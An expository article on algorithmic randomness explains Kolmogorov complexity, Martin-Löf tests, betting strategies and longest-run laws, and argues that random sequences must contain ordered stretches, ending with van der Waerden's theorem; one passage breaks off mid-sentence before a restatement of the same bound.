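# Kolmogorov randomness and whether a random sequence can be free of all predictable structure

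## What it means for a sequence to be random

Algorithmic randomness is the mathematical study of what makes a particular row of 0s and 1s random. The field combines probability theory with the theory of computation, and most of its main definitions date from the decade after 1965. Its best-known idea, which goes back to the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is that a row of bits is random when no computer program much shorter than the row can produce it. Mathematicians, and later philosophers, have used this idea to ask how disorderly things such as the digits of a number or the history of a universe can be. Mathematicians usually call a finite row of bits a *string* and an infinite one a *sequence*.

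The definition answers an old puzzle about chance. Toss a fair coin twenty times, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The outcome 00000000000000000000 has probability 2^-20, slightly less than one in a million, and so does 10010011011000111011. Most people would believe that the second string came from a fair coin and suspect that the first did not, but classical probability theory gives them no grounds for treating the strings differently, since both are equally probable. *Randomness* (Vitányi, 2001) adds a harder case, the 26-bit string 01000110110000010100111001. It looks random, but it lists the binary strings in order, starting with 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000.

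In 1819, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace divided possible outcomes into regular ones, in which people can see an easy rule, and irregular ones, which are vastly more numerous. He explained that a hundred heads in a row surprises people because it belongs to the tiny class of regular outcomes, even though it is exactly as likely as any other single outcome. Laplace did not say exactly what counts as an easy rule.

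### The shortest program

The modern answer puts a short program in place of the easy rule. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate any other computer once it has a description of it. Programs for U are themselves strings of bits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, or C(x) for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt:

C(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

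A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a program can print it using only an instruction to repeat and the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits to write. The first 10,000 binary digits of π look like coin tosses but also have low complexity, since a short program computes them. For 10,000 real coin tosses, almost always, no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. Kolmogorov proposed that the random strings are the *incompressible* ones, whose complexity is about equal to their length.

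C(x) depends on the choice of U, and an engineer could design a computer on which a chosen string has a one-bit program. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For every computer M there is a constant c such that C(x) ≤ C_M(x) + c for all strings x, where C_M is complexity measured on M. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (Franklin and Porter, 2020) gives the following proof. List all computers as M_0, M_1, M_2 and so on, and build U so that an input of e ones, then a zero, then p makes U run M_e on p. Every program for M_e then becomes a program for U that is only e + 1 bits longer, and this difference is the same for every string. Two universal computers can each imitate the other, so their complexity values never differ by more than a fixed number of bits.

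That number could still be large. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, Kolmogorov (1968) expected reasonable choices of computer to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically definite. He also thought it meaningless to ask how much information the string 0110 carries about the string 1100. Strictly, then, the twenty-bit strings in the puzzle are too short for the theory, and the contrast between them is only reliable in versions many thousands of bits long.

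Few strings can be compressed by much. If a string of length n has a program more than k bits shorter than itself, that program has at most n - k - 1 bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n-k-1) = 2^(n-k) - 1 strings that short, and each, run as a program, outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in 2^k of the 2^n strings of length n has such a program, whatever the length and whatever the computer. For example, fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter.

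This puts a number on Laplace's tiny class and also justifies the suspicion about the zeros. Suppose a 50-bit program outputs a string of a thousand zeros. The chance that a thousand coin tosses produce those zeros directly is 2^-1000, while the chance that fifty tosses produce the program is 2^-50. By Vitányi's reckoning, a simple cause is therefore about 2^950 times more likely than coin tossing to have produced the zeros. An incompressible string has no short program to serve as a rival explanation, so no such comparison counts against it.

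Kolmogorov complexity depends on the string, not on how it was produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes randomness of the process from randomness of the product. If a fair coin lands tails a thousand times in a row, the process is random but the product is very orderly.

No program can compute C(x) for every x. If one could, a small program could go through the strings of length n in order and output the first whose complexity is at least n. That program would consist of fixed instructions plus the number n, which takes about log2(n) bits to write. For large n, the program would be far shorter than n bits, contradicting the string's complexity of at least n. So although almost all strings are incompressible, there is no general procedure for identifying them.

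### Tests for infinite sequences

Randomness in finite strings is a matter of degree. A million-bit string that a program can shorten by three bits is hardly different from one that no program can shorten, so any cut-off between random and non-random strings is a convention. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory*, held that a clear division appears only with infinite sequences. The natural proposal is to call an infinite sequence random if there is a constant c such that, for every n, its first n bits have complexity at least n - c.

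No sequence satisfies this condition. Kolmogorov pointed out that random sequences contain long runs of zeros and of ones, which a program can describe briefly. Vitányi gives a general argument. The first m bits of any sequence appear at some position n, roughly 2^m, in the ordered list 0, 1, 00, 01, and so on. A program for the first n bits of the sequence can therefore leave out the first m. It contains the remaining n - m bits, counts them, works out n from the count with a fixed amount of extra information, and looks up the n-th string in the list, which is the missing opening. This saves m bits, or about log2(n), less a constant. Since m can be as large as one likes, the complexity of the first n bits falls below n - c for infinitely many n, whatever the constant c.

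Per Martin-Löf, who worked with Kolmogorov in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, took a different approach. *The Definition of Random Sequences* (Martin-Löf, 1966) builds on the way statisticians reject the hypothesis of a fair coin, at some significance level, when the data fall in a region that a fair coin would rarely reach. A *Martin-Löf test* is an infinite list of such regions, U_1, U_2, U_3 and so on. A single program generates the whole list by printing strings for each k, and U_k is the set of all sequences that begin with one of the strings printed for k. The fair-coin probability of U_k is at most 2^-k. A sequence *fails* the test if it lies in every region, and a sequence that fails no Martin-Löf test is *Martin-Löf random*.

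A simple test of this kind detects sequences with a 1 in every odd position. Let U_k be the set of sequences whose first k odd positions all hold a 1. The probability of U_k is 2^-k, and a program can list the opening strings that put a sequence in U_k. A sequence of fair coin flips has a one in two chance of being in U_1 and a one in 1,024 chance of being in U_10. Only a sequence with a 1 in every odd position is in every U_k.

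A program must generate the test, because otherwise no sequence would be random. For any sequence x, we could let U_k be the set of sequences that agree with x on the first k bits. Each U_k has probability 2^-k, which is small enough for a test, and x lies in all of them, so x would fail. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so there are only countably many tests. Each test rejects a set of sequences with probability zero, and the union of countably many such sets also has probability zero. A sequence of fair coin tosses is therefore Martin-Löf random with probability 1.

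Martin-Löf combined all the tests into one. He showed that a program can list every test, and then defined the k-th region of a new test as the union of region k + 1 of test 1, region k + 2 of test 2, region k + 3 of test 3, and so on. The probabilities add up to at most 2^-(k+1) + 2^-(k+2) + ... = 2^-k, so the union is a legitimate test, and any sequence that fails one of the tests on the list also fails this universal one. A Martin-Löf random sequence therefore obeys every law of chance that such a test can check. For example, its proportion of ones tends to one half, and it satisfies the law of the iterated logarithm, which fixes how far the running count of ones strays from half the number of bits in the long run.

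For finite strings, he found that the highest level at which a string of length n fails the universal test differs by at most a constant from n minus the string's Kolmogorov complexity, when the program is given n as input. An incompressible string therefore passes every statistical test that can be programmed, apart from a constant shift in the level.

### Programs that mark their own end

For infinite sequences, the two approaches agree only if the definition of a program is changed. The argument that made complexity dip relied on the computer's ability to see where its input stops, which let a program's length carry information beyond its bits. The new definition allows only programs that mark their own end, so no valid program is the beginning of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these programs to telephone numbers. The exchange connects a call as soon as it has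 a complete number, because no longer number starts with the same digits. The length of the shortest such program that outputs x is the *prefix-free complexity* K(x).

Marking where a string ends takes extra bits. The crude method is to write as many ones as the string has bits, then a zero, then the string, which more than doubles the length. A much shorter encoding uses this method only for the string's length, then gives the string itself unchanged. For a million-bit string, whose length takes 20 bits to write, this adds 20 ones, a zero and the 20 bits of the length, or 41 bits in all.

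With this change Kolmogorov's original idea works. By the *Levin-Schnorr theorem*, the Martin-Löf random sequences are exactly those whose opening stretches no program of this kind can shorten by more than a fixed allowance. Each such sequence has its own allowance c, and for every n,

K(first n bits) ≥ n - c.

The theorem matters because it connects two things that seem to have little in common, the length of computer programs and statistical tests. Franklin and Porter describe the link in both directions. When programs can compress the opening stretches of a sequence by more and more bits, the amounts of compression serve as the levels of a test that the sequence fails. Conversely, given a test, one can build a computer that compresses every sequence that fails it.

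### Betting against a sequence

The oldest approach to defining random sequences, proposed by the mathematician Richard von Mises in 1919, was based on gambling. He called a sequence random if the proportion of ones tends to a limit and no system for choosing which tosses to bet on can change that limit. He did not specify which systems to allow, and he could not allow all of them, because for any sequence there is a rule that picks out exactly its ones. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed allowing only the systems that a program could carry out. But in 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville had already shown that, for any such list of systems, some sequences satisfy the definition with a limiting proportion of one half, yet never have more zeros than ones up to any point. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero.

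Von Mises's gambler could choose when to bet but always staked the same amount. Ville allowed the stakes to vary. A *betting strategy*, which mathematicians call a martingale, is a rule that stakes money at fair odds on bits not yet seen. Write d(s) for the gambler's capital after the string s has appeared. The capital is never negative, and fairness means that

d(s) = [d(s0) + d(s1)] / 2,

where s0 and s1 are s followed by a 0 or a 1. Whatever the gambler gains if the next bit is 1, she loses if it is 0. The strategy *succeeds* on a sequence if the capital grows without bound as the bits come in.

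If a sequence has a 1 in every odd position, a gambler can double her money every two bits by staking everything on 1 at the odd positions and nothing at the even ones. She can also profit from weaker regularities. Suppose ones make up three quarters of a sequence in the long run and she stakes half her capital on 1 every time. Each 1 multiplies her capital by 1.5 and each 0 halves it, so in the long run it grows by an average factor of about 1.14 per bit. The same bias allows a program to describe the first n bits in about 0.81n bits. This saves about 0.19 bits for each bit of the sequence, which matches her rate of growth, since 2^0.19 is about 1.14. A regularity that a gambler can exploit can usually be used to compress the sequence too.

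A Martin-Löf test can be turned into a betting strategy just as directly. For each k, let d_k(s) be the probability that a sequence beginning with s lands in U_k if a fair coin supplies the remaining bits. Each d_k obeys the fairness condition, starts at 2^-k or less, and reaches 1 once the bits seen so far guarantee membership in U_k. A gambler who plays all the d_k at once starts with at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 unit. On a sequence that lies in every U_k, each d_k eventually reaches 1, so the gambler's total grows without bound.

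The program behind the test lists U_k piece by piece and may never finish, so the gambler can approximate the probability from below but may never learn how close she is. Her capital is therefore *computably enumerable*, a weaker condition than being computable, which requires a program that can calculate the amount to any requested precision. The German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that a sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no computably enumerable strategy succeeds on it. He also doubted that something a gambler cannot calculate should be called a strategy. Franklin and Porter accordingly list a separate notion of randomness, which requires only that no *computable* strategy succeed on the sequence. Every Martin-Löf random sequence meets this requirement, but so do some sequences that fail a Martin-Löf test.

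Randomness can be understood in three ways. A random sequence is incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than an opening stretch of the sequence can produce that stretch. It is typical, meaning "not special in any effectively describable way" (Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild 2026, *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*). And it is unpredictable, meaning that no betting strategy can win unlimited money on it. When these ideas are defined using prefix-free programs, Martin-Löf tests and computably enumerable strategies, respectively, they pick out exactly the same sequences. This is the main reason for treating Martin-Löf's definition as the standard one.

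Ray Solomonoff, in the United States, was the first to measure complexity by program length, in the early 1960s. Kolmogorov, by his own account, reached similar conclusions in 1963 and 1964 before he knew of Solomonoff's work, and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently as an undergraduate in New York. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, names all three, "and others". Martin-Löf's tests followed in 1966. In 1973, Leonid Levin and Schnorr each published a first link between randomness and the complexity of a sequence's opening stretches, using variant measures of complexity. Levin and Chaitin introduced the prefix-free measure soon afterwards. Schnorr's contribution to the final form of the theorem first appeared, without a proof, in a paper by Chaitin.

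### Four things "structure" can mean

Whether a random sequence can be free of all structure depends on what "random" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

*Local order* is a finite patterned stretch within a longer sequence, such as a hundred zeros in a row or a hundred perfectly alternating bits. Every finite string appears infinitely often in a Martin-Löf random sequence, because leaving one out would be a regularity that a gambler could exploit. A long run of zeros is therefore not evidence against a sequence's randomness.

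Every sequence of bits, including a random one, has some order simply because it is made of bits. Among any three bits, at least two are equal, since a bit has only two possible values. Less obvious patterns are also unavoidable. Because every sequence has order of this kind, such order is not evidence of a law, a cause or a design.

A *statistical regularity* is a property of the whole sequence that does not determine its individual bits. For example, half of the bits are ones in the limit. Normality is a stronger regularity. In a *normal sequence*, every block of k bits appears with limiting frequency 2^-k, so 0110 makes up one sixteenth of all four-bit blocks. Martin-Löf random sequences must have these regularities, so they are not lawless in the everyday sense. Kolmogorov distinguished randomness as the absence of any regularity from the "stochastic" randomness of probability theory.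 Vitányi remarks that passing every randomness test is itself a form of regularity, and wonders whether nature might be more lawless than such sequences.

*Predictable structure* is a regularity that some computable betting strategy can use to succeed. A Martin-Löf random sequence has none, because every computable strategy is also computably enumerable and no computably enumerable strategy succeeds on such a sequence. A sequence with good statistics can still have predictable structure. For example, there are normal sequences that a short program writes out bit by bit, and a gambler who runs that program never loses a bet. The definition is limited to computable strategies because for any sequence, random or not, there is a strategy that always stakes everything on the correct next bit. If every strategy counted, no sequence would be free of predictable structure.

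## A million coin tosses and the ordered stretches they must contain

A long string of bits with no run of ten zeros has a regularity that a program can use to compress it. Every long incompressible string must therefore contain runs of ten zeros, so it cannot be free of all order. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a string of 1,000,000 bits.

### The missing block

Cut the string into 100,000 blocks of ten bits. A block can show any of 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, from 0000000000 to 1111111111. If no block is all zeros, only 1,023 patterns are in use, so the string is one of 1,023^100,000 strings of this restricted kind. A program can number these strings and pick out the right one by its number, which takes

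100,000 × log2(1,023) ≈ 999,859 bits.

This is 141 bits fewer than the string has.

The program also has to contain the rule for rebuilding the string. This includes the length of the blocks, how many there are, which pattern is absent, and instructions to write the number in base 1,023 and replace each digit with a block. On a computer suited to such tasks, the rule takes fewer than 141 bits, so the string is compressible. On a less suited one it may take more, but a long enough string is still compressible, because the saving grows in proportion to the string's length while the rule hardly grows. At 100 million bits the saving is about 14,100 bits. A long enough incompressible string must therefore contain a block of every pattern, including all zeros. Li and Vitányi (2008), in *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications*, conclude that "the very incompressibility of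 x requires that it have compressible substrings".

A fair coin produces a string with no all-zero block with probability (1,023/1,024)^100,000, or about 2^-141. The exponent matches the earlier 141 because the rarity of a property determines how many bits it can save. If only one string in 2^s has some property, a program can identify a string with that property by a number s bits shorter than the string. The net saving is s bits minus the bits needed to describe the property.

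The same exchange rate limits the number of all-zero blocks. Coin tossing would produce about 98 on average. A program could save about 70 bits if the string had exactly 20 and about 64 bits if it had exactly 200, while stating the count takes at most 17 bits. So an incompressible string contains roughly as many all-zero blocks as coin tossing would produce.

Vitányi gives the general theorem. Let x be a string of n bits that no program can shorten by more than δ bits, and let y be a block of l bits, where l is at most log2(n). Count every place in x where y begins, including places where blocks overlap. The expected count is n·2^-l, and the actual count differs from it by less than

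A random sequence of a million coin tosses should contain about 977 runs of ten heads, counting overlapping runs, because each of the million starting positions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beginning one (treating the sequence as a loop). More generally, a block y of l tosses is expected to appear n · 2^-l times in a sequence of n tosses. If the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity given n is at least n - δ, the actual count differs from the expected count by at most √(α · n · 2^-l), with α = [K(y|n) + log2(l) + δ + c] · (1 - 2^-l) · l · 4 ln 2. Here K(y|n) is the prefix complexity of the block given n, and c is a constant. When the block is short compared with log2(n) and δ is small, this bound is smaller than the expected count, so a sufficiently long random sequence must contain the block.

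Here K(y|n) is the prefix-free complexity of y when the program is given n, and c is a constant. The margin is narrower for simple blocks because a short program can produce them. The expected count for a block of ten zeros in a million bits is 977. If the bracketed quantity were 10, the actual count would be between about 460 and 1,500 by the theorem.

The argument weakens as the blocks get longer. With blocks of twelve bits, a missing pattern saves only 29 bits, and with blocks of fourteen only 6, which is fewer than it takes to state any rule. Vitányi accordingly guarantees that an incompressible string contains every block of up to log2(n) - 2 log2(log2(n)) bits, less a constant. For a million bits, that is about eleven bits less the constant. He can guarantee somewhat longer runs of zeros because they are simpler to describe than most blocks.

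Perfect balance between zeros and ones is also a regularity. About one million-bit string in 1,250 has exactly 500,000 ones, so a program can describe such a string with about ten fewer bits. Vitányi notes the odd consequence that no string of maximal complexity has about as many ones as zeros. A large imbalance saves more, about 36 bits for a string with 503,000 ones, not counting the bits needed to state that number. Typical incompressible strings are a few hundred ones away from balance.

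T. L. Fine proved in 1970 that the proportion of ones in a string of high complexity also settles down early and then fluctuates little. Li and Vitányi comment that the proportion appears to converge "because of, and not in spite of," the irregularity of the data.

### The same argument as a bet

A gambler who knew that no ten-bit block was all zeros could bet only when a block opened with nine zeros. The tenth bit would then have to be a 1, so she could stake everything on it. The block 0000000001 should appear about 98 times, and she would double her money each time.

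She can do better with a system that wins on every block. At the start of each block she divides her capital equally among the 1,023 permitted patterns. At fair odds the pattern that appears pays 1,024 times the amount she put on it, so her capital grows by a factor of 1,024/1,023 whichever pattern it is. To play the same system bit by bit, she stakes 1/1,023 of her capital on a 1 at the first position. If a 0 appears instead, she stakes 1/511 of what remains on a 1 at the second position, then 1/255 at the third, and so on, until after nine zeros she stakes everything. As soon as a 1 appears, she stops betting until the next block.

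After 100,000 blocks, her one unit of capital has grown to (1,024/1,023)^100,000, or about 2^141 units, which is roughly 3 followed by 42 zeros. The exponent, 141, is the number of bits the program saved. If an infinite sequence never contained an all-zero block, her capital would grow without bound, so the absence of such blocks is a predictable structure in the exact sense.

She does not need to know which pattern is missing. She can split her money equally among 1,024 accounts, each betting on the absence of a different pattern. Most of the accounts soon go broke, but the one betting on the absence of the missing pattern still grows 2^141-fold, so the split costs her only ten of the 141 doublings.

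### Why a run of zeros gives nothing away

The gambler's system fails on an incompressible string because the all-zero blocks occur, but she can't exploit those blocks either. A million fair tosses contain about 490 runs of ten or more zeros, and about half of those continue to an eleventh, so if she bets on an eleventh zero each time, she wins about as often as she loses. Even after nineteen zeros in a row, the next bit is still a fair toss.

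A program that shortens a sequence by leaving out its ordered stretches must also record where they were. The chance that twenty heads in a row begin at a given toss is 2^-20, so we expect about one such stretch in a million tosses. The longest run of heads is usually about 19 or 20. It is at least 17 in about 98 cases out of 100, and at least 23 in only about 6. Leaving out a run of 20 heads would save 20 bits, but the run could go back in any of a million places, and specifying the right one takes log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, which cancels the saving.

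The two figures agree for a general reason. In n tosses, runs of k heads become rare once 2^k exceeds n, or equivalently once k exceeds log2(n), which is also the number of bits needed to specify one of n positions. The same reasoning applies to repetitions. The longest stretch that appears twice in a million tosses has about 38 bits, and a program that copies it must specify two positions at 20 bits each, or 40 bits in total.

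A run of identical tosses makes the string compressible if the run is longer than the description of its position and length. A run of 60 zeros would save 60 bits, and stating its position and length would take about 31. The probability that a million fair tosses contain such a run is below one in a trillion. A shorter run can also make the string compressible if its position is easy to describe. If the string began with 20 zeros, a program would not need to state a position and would save nearly all of the 20 bits, but only about one string in a million begins that way.

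Li and Vitányi turn this into an inequality. If a string x of n bits contains a stretch v of l bits, then

C(x) ≤ C(v) + n - l + 4 log2(n) + a constant,

because a program can store a short program for v, the rest of x, and enough information to put the pieces together. If x is incompressible, it follows that no stretch of it can be compressible by more than about 4 log2(n) bits, or 80 bits for a string of a million. Their way of marking the pieces is generous, and the true cost of location is nearer to log2(n).

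### The law of the longest run

In 1970, Erdős and Rényi, in *On a New Law of Large Numbers*, gave the rule about longest runs a precise form. For any number c below 1, it is certain (in the sense of probability 1) that from some point on the first N tosses always contain a run of c·log2(N) heads. Their main theorem covers stretches that are longer and only partly ordered. Pay a player one unit for heads and charge her one for tails, and look for the stretch of c·log2(N) tosses, with c now at least 1, that has the highest average gain. As N grows, this best average tends to the number α between 0 and 1 that satisfies

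1/c = 1 - h((1 + α)/2),

where h(q) = q·log2(1/q) + (1 - q)·log2(1/(1 - q)) is the number of bits per toss that a program needs for a record with a share q of heads. With c = 1 the solution is α = 1, an unbroken run. With c = 2 it is about 0.78, meaning 89 percent heads. In a million tosses, such stretches are forty tosses long, and the best of them usually has 33 to 35 heads.

The number of bits needed to specify a stretch's location also explains this formula. A stretch of K tosses with a share q of heads can be compressed by K·(1 - h(q)) bits, and specifying its location takes log2(N) bits. Setting these equal, with K = c·log2(N) and q = (1 + α)/2, gives the formula. At every length, the stretch with the largest share of heads therefore saves just enough bits to specify its own location.

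Erdős and Révész, in *On the Length of the Longest Head-Run*, found exactly how far the longest run can rise above log2(N). For any sequence of lengths g(1), g(2), g(3), ..., with probability 1 the longest run in the first N tosses reaches g(N) for infinitely many N if the sum of all the numbers 2^-g(N) is infinite, and for only finitely many N if the sum is finite. With g(N) = log2(N) the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite, so the longest run reaches log2(N) for infinitely many N. With g(N) = 2 log2(N) the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which is finite, so the longest run reaches 2 log2(N) for only finitely many N.

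People who make up coin tosses tend to leave out these ordered stretches. In the experiment reported in *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation*, participants' sequences of ten had exactly five heads more often than chance would produce, and participants switched between heads and tails too often, which shortens runs. People also misjudge sequences made by others. According to *The role of the working memory storage component*, earlier experiments found that people judge a series to be more random when 60 to 70 percent of tosses differ from the one before than when the correct 50 percent do. About 96 in 100 sequences of 200 fair tosses contain a run of six or more heads or tails, but most people hesitate to write down more than four or five in a row.

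The error is large enough for a gambler to profit from. If 60 percent of tosses differ from the one before and she always bets a fifth of her money on a change at even odds, she will typically have about 56 times her starting money after 200 tosses.

The effect is better established than its cause. Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, argue that the supposed misperception may reflect real features of chance as people with limited memory experience it, a few tosses at a time. Experience also seems to matter. In *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, participants with the most exposure to real sequences lowered their switching rate to one half, both in the sequences they invented and in those they judged to be random. This counts against the view that limited memory alone forces people to switch too often when they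 produce a sequence.

### Every finite string, infinitely often

A small change to the missing-block argument proves that a Martin-Löf random sequence contains every finite string. If the sequence is divided into blocks of k bits and no block equals some k-bit string w, a gambler can spread her capital over the other 2^k - 1 patterns and multiply it by 2^k/(2^k - 1) in every block. Even when k is large and this factor is barely above 1, her capital grows without bound over infinitely many blocks. Her strategy is computable, and no computable strategy succeeds on a Martin-Löf random sequence, so w must occur.

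The string w must also occur infinitely often. Six copies of w in a row form another finite string, which must appear somewhere in the sequence by the argument just given, so w cannot occur only five times. The same reasoning rules out any other finite number of occurrences.

The proof can also use a Martin-Löf test. For a run of ten zeros, let U_j be the set of sequences whose first 710·j blocks of ten digits include no all-zero block. The probability that a group of 710 blocks contains no all-zero block is just under one half, so U_j has probability at most 2^-j. A program can list the opening strings that put a sequence in U_j. A sequence with no all-zero block is in every U_j, so it fails the test.

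A random sequence therefore contains infinitely many runs of a million zeros. It can still have no predictable structure, because these runs are extremely rare and nothing earlier in the sequence helps predict them. In the long run, such a stretch begins at one position in 2^1,000,000, as in fair coin tossing.

### Dips in complexity

The long runs that Kolmogorov saw as an obstacle to defining random sequences by plain complexity lower that complexity by a definite amount. Suppose that bits 700,001 to 700,019 of some random sequence are all ones. A program for the first 700,019 bits can store the first 700,000, count them, and append as many ones as the whole part of log2(700,000), which is 19. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, the program is 19 bits shorter than its output. It doesn't have to state the run's position or length, because the run comes at the end and the program computes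 its length from the length of the stored part. In the first million bits of the same sequence, the run is no longer at the end, so a program would have to specify its position, which uses up the saving.

When an opening stretch of an infinite sequence ends in a long run, its complexity dips relative to its length. Each time the length doubles, say from 500,000 to 1,000,000 bits, on average one opening stretch of n bits in that range is followed by a run of log2(n) ones, rounded down. The length can keep doubling forever, so the dips never stop. Michiel van Lambalgen's thesis chapter *Kolmogorov–complexity* contains a proof along these lines for all Martin-Löf random sequences, using runs slightly shorter than log2(n).

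Dips do not depend on long runs. Vitányi's argument from the ordered list of strings shows that every sequence, random or not, has dips of about log2(n) less a constant. Martin-Löf's own result removes the constant, so that the complexity of the first n bits falls to n - log2(n) or lower for infinitely many n. To prove it, Li and Vitányi treat each infinite sequence as the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1, and bend that interval into a circle. They lay arcs end to end around the circle, the n-th with length 1/n. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, the arcs circle endlessly, and every sequence lies in infinitely many of them. The strings of length n divide the circle into 2^n equal pieces, and the n-th arc touches only about 2^n/n of those. So whenever a sequence lies in the n-th arc, a program given n can identify its first n bits by a number of about n - log2(n)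 bits. Slightly shorter arcs absorb the leftover constants, and the program can work out n from its own length.

The theorem holds for other depths too. If f is a computable function and the sum of 2^-f(n) over all n is infinite, then every sequence dips to n - f(n) infinitely often. Martin-Löf also proved, as Miller and Yu recount in *Oscillation in the Initial Segment Complexity of Random Reals*, that if the sum is finite, almost every sequence dips that far only finitely often, even when the program is given n. Erdős and Révész found the same dividing line for longest runs. For example, every sequence has infinitely many dips of log2(n), but almost every sequence has only finitely many dips of 2 log2(n).

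The complexity recovers between dips. For almost every sequence, there is a constant c such that the first n bits have complexity at least n - c for infinitely many n. According to Vitányi, any sequence with this property is Martin-Löf random.

Martin-Löf published the theorem in 1971, though Li and Vitányi trace the proof to an unpublished manuscript of 1965. It troubled some of his contemporaries. Schnorr called it "hard to comprehend" and saw it as the main obstacle to a common theory of finite and infinite random sequences. Van Lambalgen found their surprise hard to understand. Mathematicians already knew that sequences of n coin tosses contain runs of nearly log2(n), and had known since 1928 of patterns that no sequence can avoid, so there was little reason to expect total chaos. He also thought the dips in complexity answered the old question of how a random sequence can obey statistical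 laws if randomness means the absence of regularity. Statistical regularities do lower complexity, but only by amounts of the order of log2(n), which are small compared with n.

Prefix-free complexity also goes up and down, but this does not undermine the definition of randomness. Because the programs must mark their own ends, a typical string of n bits has complexity of about n + K(n). In a Martin-Löf random sequence, the dips remove part of the extra K(n) but never all of it. Miller and Yu cite Chaitin's theorem that the excess of K(first n bits) over n tends to infinity for such a sequence. They also prove a more exact version, that a sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if the sum of 2^(n - K(first n bits)) over all n is finite.

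### How long a given passage takes to appear

An infinite random sequence contains every finite passage, but a finite one need not. A given passage of k bits begins at any particular toss with probability 2^-k, so the average wait for it is about 2^k tosses. The exact figure depends on the passage. To get k zeros in a row, one must first get k - 1 zeros and then toss once more, and half the time that toss is a 1 and the count starts again. If E_k is the average wait, then E_k = E_(k-1) + 1 + E_k/2, which gives E_k = 2^(k+1) - 2. Ten zeros take 2,046 tosses on average, whereas 0000000001 takes 1,024. Both passages are equally frequent in the long run, but occurrences of ten zeros come in clusters, since a run of eleven zeros contains two of them, and the clusters are further apart.

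A particular passage of 20 bits has about a 61 percent chance of appearing in a million tosses, and a particular passage of 30 bits has less than one chance in a thousand. Making the string much longer only slightly increases the length of the passages it must contain. By Vitányi's theorem, an incompressible string of a trillion bits, enough to fill a 125-gigabyte disk, contains every passage of about 29 bits, minus a constant. At the usual eight bits per character, 29 bits hold three characters.

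A book of a million bits has about 125,000 characters, and the wait for it is about 2^1,000,000 tosses, a number with 301,030 digits. An incompressible string of ordinary length cannot contain the book. Li and Vitányi expect the bits of *Romeo and Juliet* to compress to a quarter of their original length or less. At that rate, compressing the book would save 750,000 bits, while their inequality allows a stretch of an incompressible trillion-bit string to save only about 160. A string would need at least 2^187,500 bits, a number with more than 56,000 digits, to contain the book. This minimum relies on their generous allowance for the bits needed to locate the book, and a smaller allowance would raise it.

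The same arithmetic applies to longer ordered stretches, such as those where, on some proposals, observers might live in an otherwise random universe. An infinite random sequence contains every such stretch, but each additional bit the stretch must have doubles the typical distance to its first occurrence.

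## Nine bits and the patterns no sequence can avoid

Some patterns occur in every long enough string of bits, whether it comes from a coin, a short program or a person trying to avoid them. A run of ten zeros is not one of these patterns, since the string 010101... never contains one. Long random strings contain such runs only because coin tossing would almost never leave them out.

The best-known example is equally spaced equal bits, such as zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9. In 1927 the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden proved that for every number k there is a length N such that every string of N bits contains k equally spaced equal bits. So in any infinite sequence of bits, at least one of the two symbols occurs in equally spaced runs of every finite length. The theorem also holds for strings with three or more symbols, though N is then larger.

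Van der Waerden believed he was proving a conjecture by a Dutch colleague, Baudet, who had died in 1921. Bergelson and Richter (2026), in *Van der Waerden's theorem on arithmetic progressions*, recount that Issai Schur had conjectured something slightly stronger, as a step towards a result about remainders of square numbers. When John von Neumann told him about the proof, Schur was excited for a few minutes and then disappointed, because the theorem did not settle his own problem. A few days later, his student Alfred Brauer used the theorem to solve it.

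### Building a string without the pattern

For k = 3 the threshold is nine bits. The string 00110011 shows that eight are not enough. Its zeros are in positions 1, 2, 5 and 6 and its ones in positions 3, 4, 7 and 8, and neither set contains three equally spaced positions. Adding a ninth bit to this string always creates three, because a 0 gives zeros in positions 1, 5 and 9, and a 1 gives ones in positions 7, 8 and 9.

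Suppose someone starts with 0011 and tries to continue without ever making three equally spaced equal bits.

- The fifth bit must be 0, because a 1 would put ones in positions 3, 4 and 5.
- The sixth bit can be either. Suppose it is 0.
- The seventh bit must be 1, because a 0 would put zeros in positions 5, 6 and 7.
- The eighth bit must be 1, because a 0 would put zeros in positions 2, 5 and 8.
- The ninth bit cannot be either.

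The sixth bit must be 0 if the string is to reach eight bits without the pattern. If it were 1, an eighth bit of 1 would put ones in positions 4, 6 and 8, and an eighth bit of 0 would put zeros in positions 2, 5 and 8. Avoiding the pattern therefore makes the string predictable. A gambler who knows that an eight-bit string lacks the pattern and has seen it begin with 0011 can predict the other four bits with certainty and, at fair odds, multiply her money by 16.

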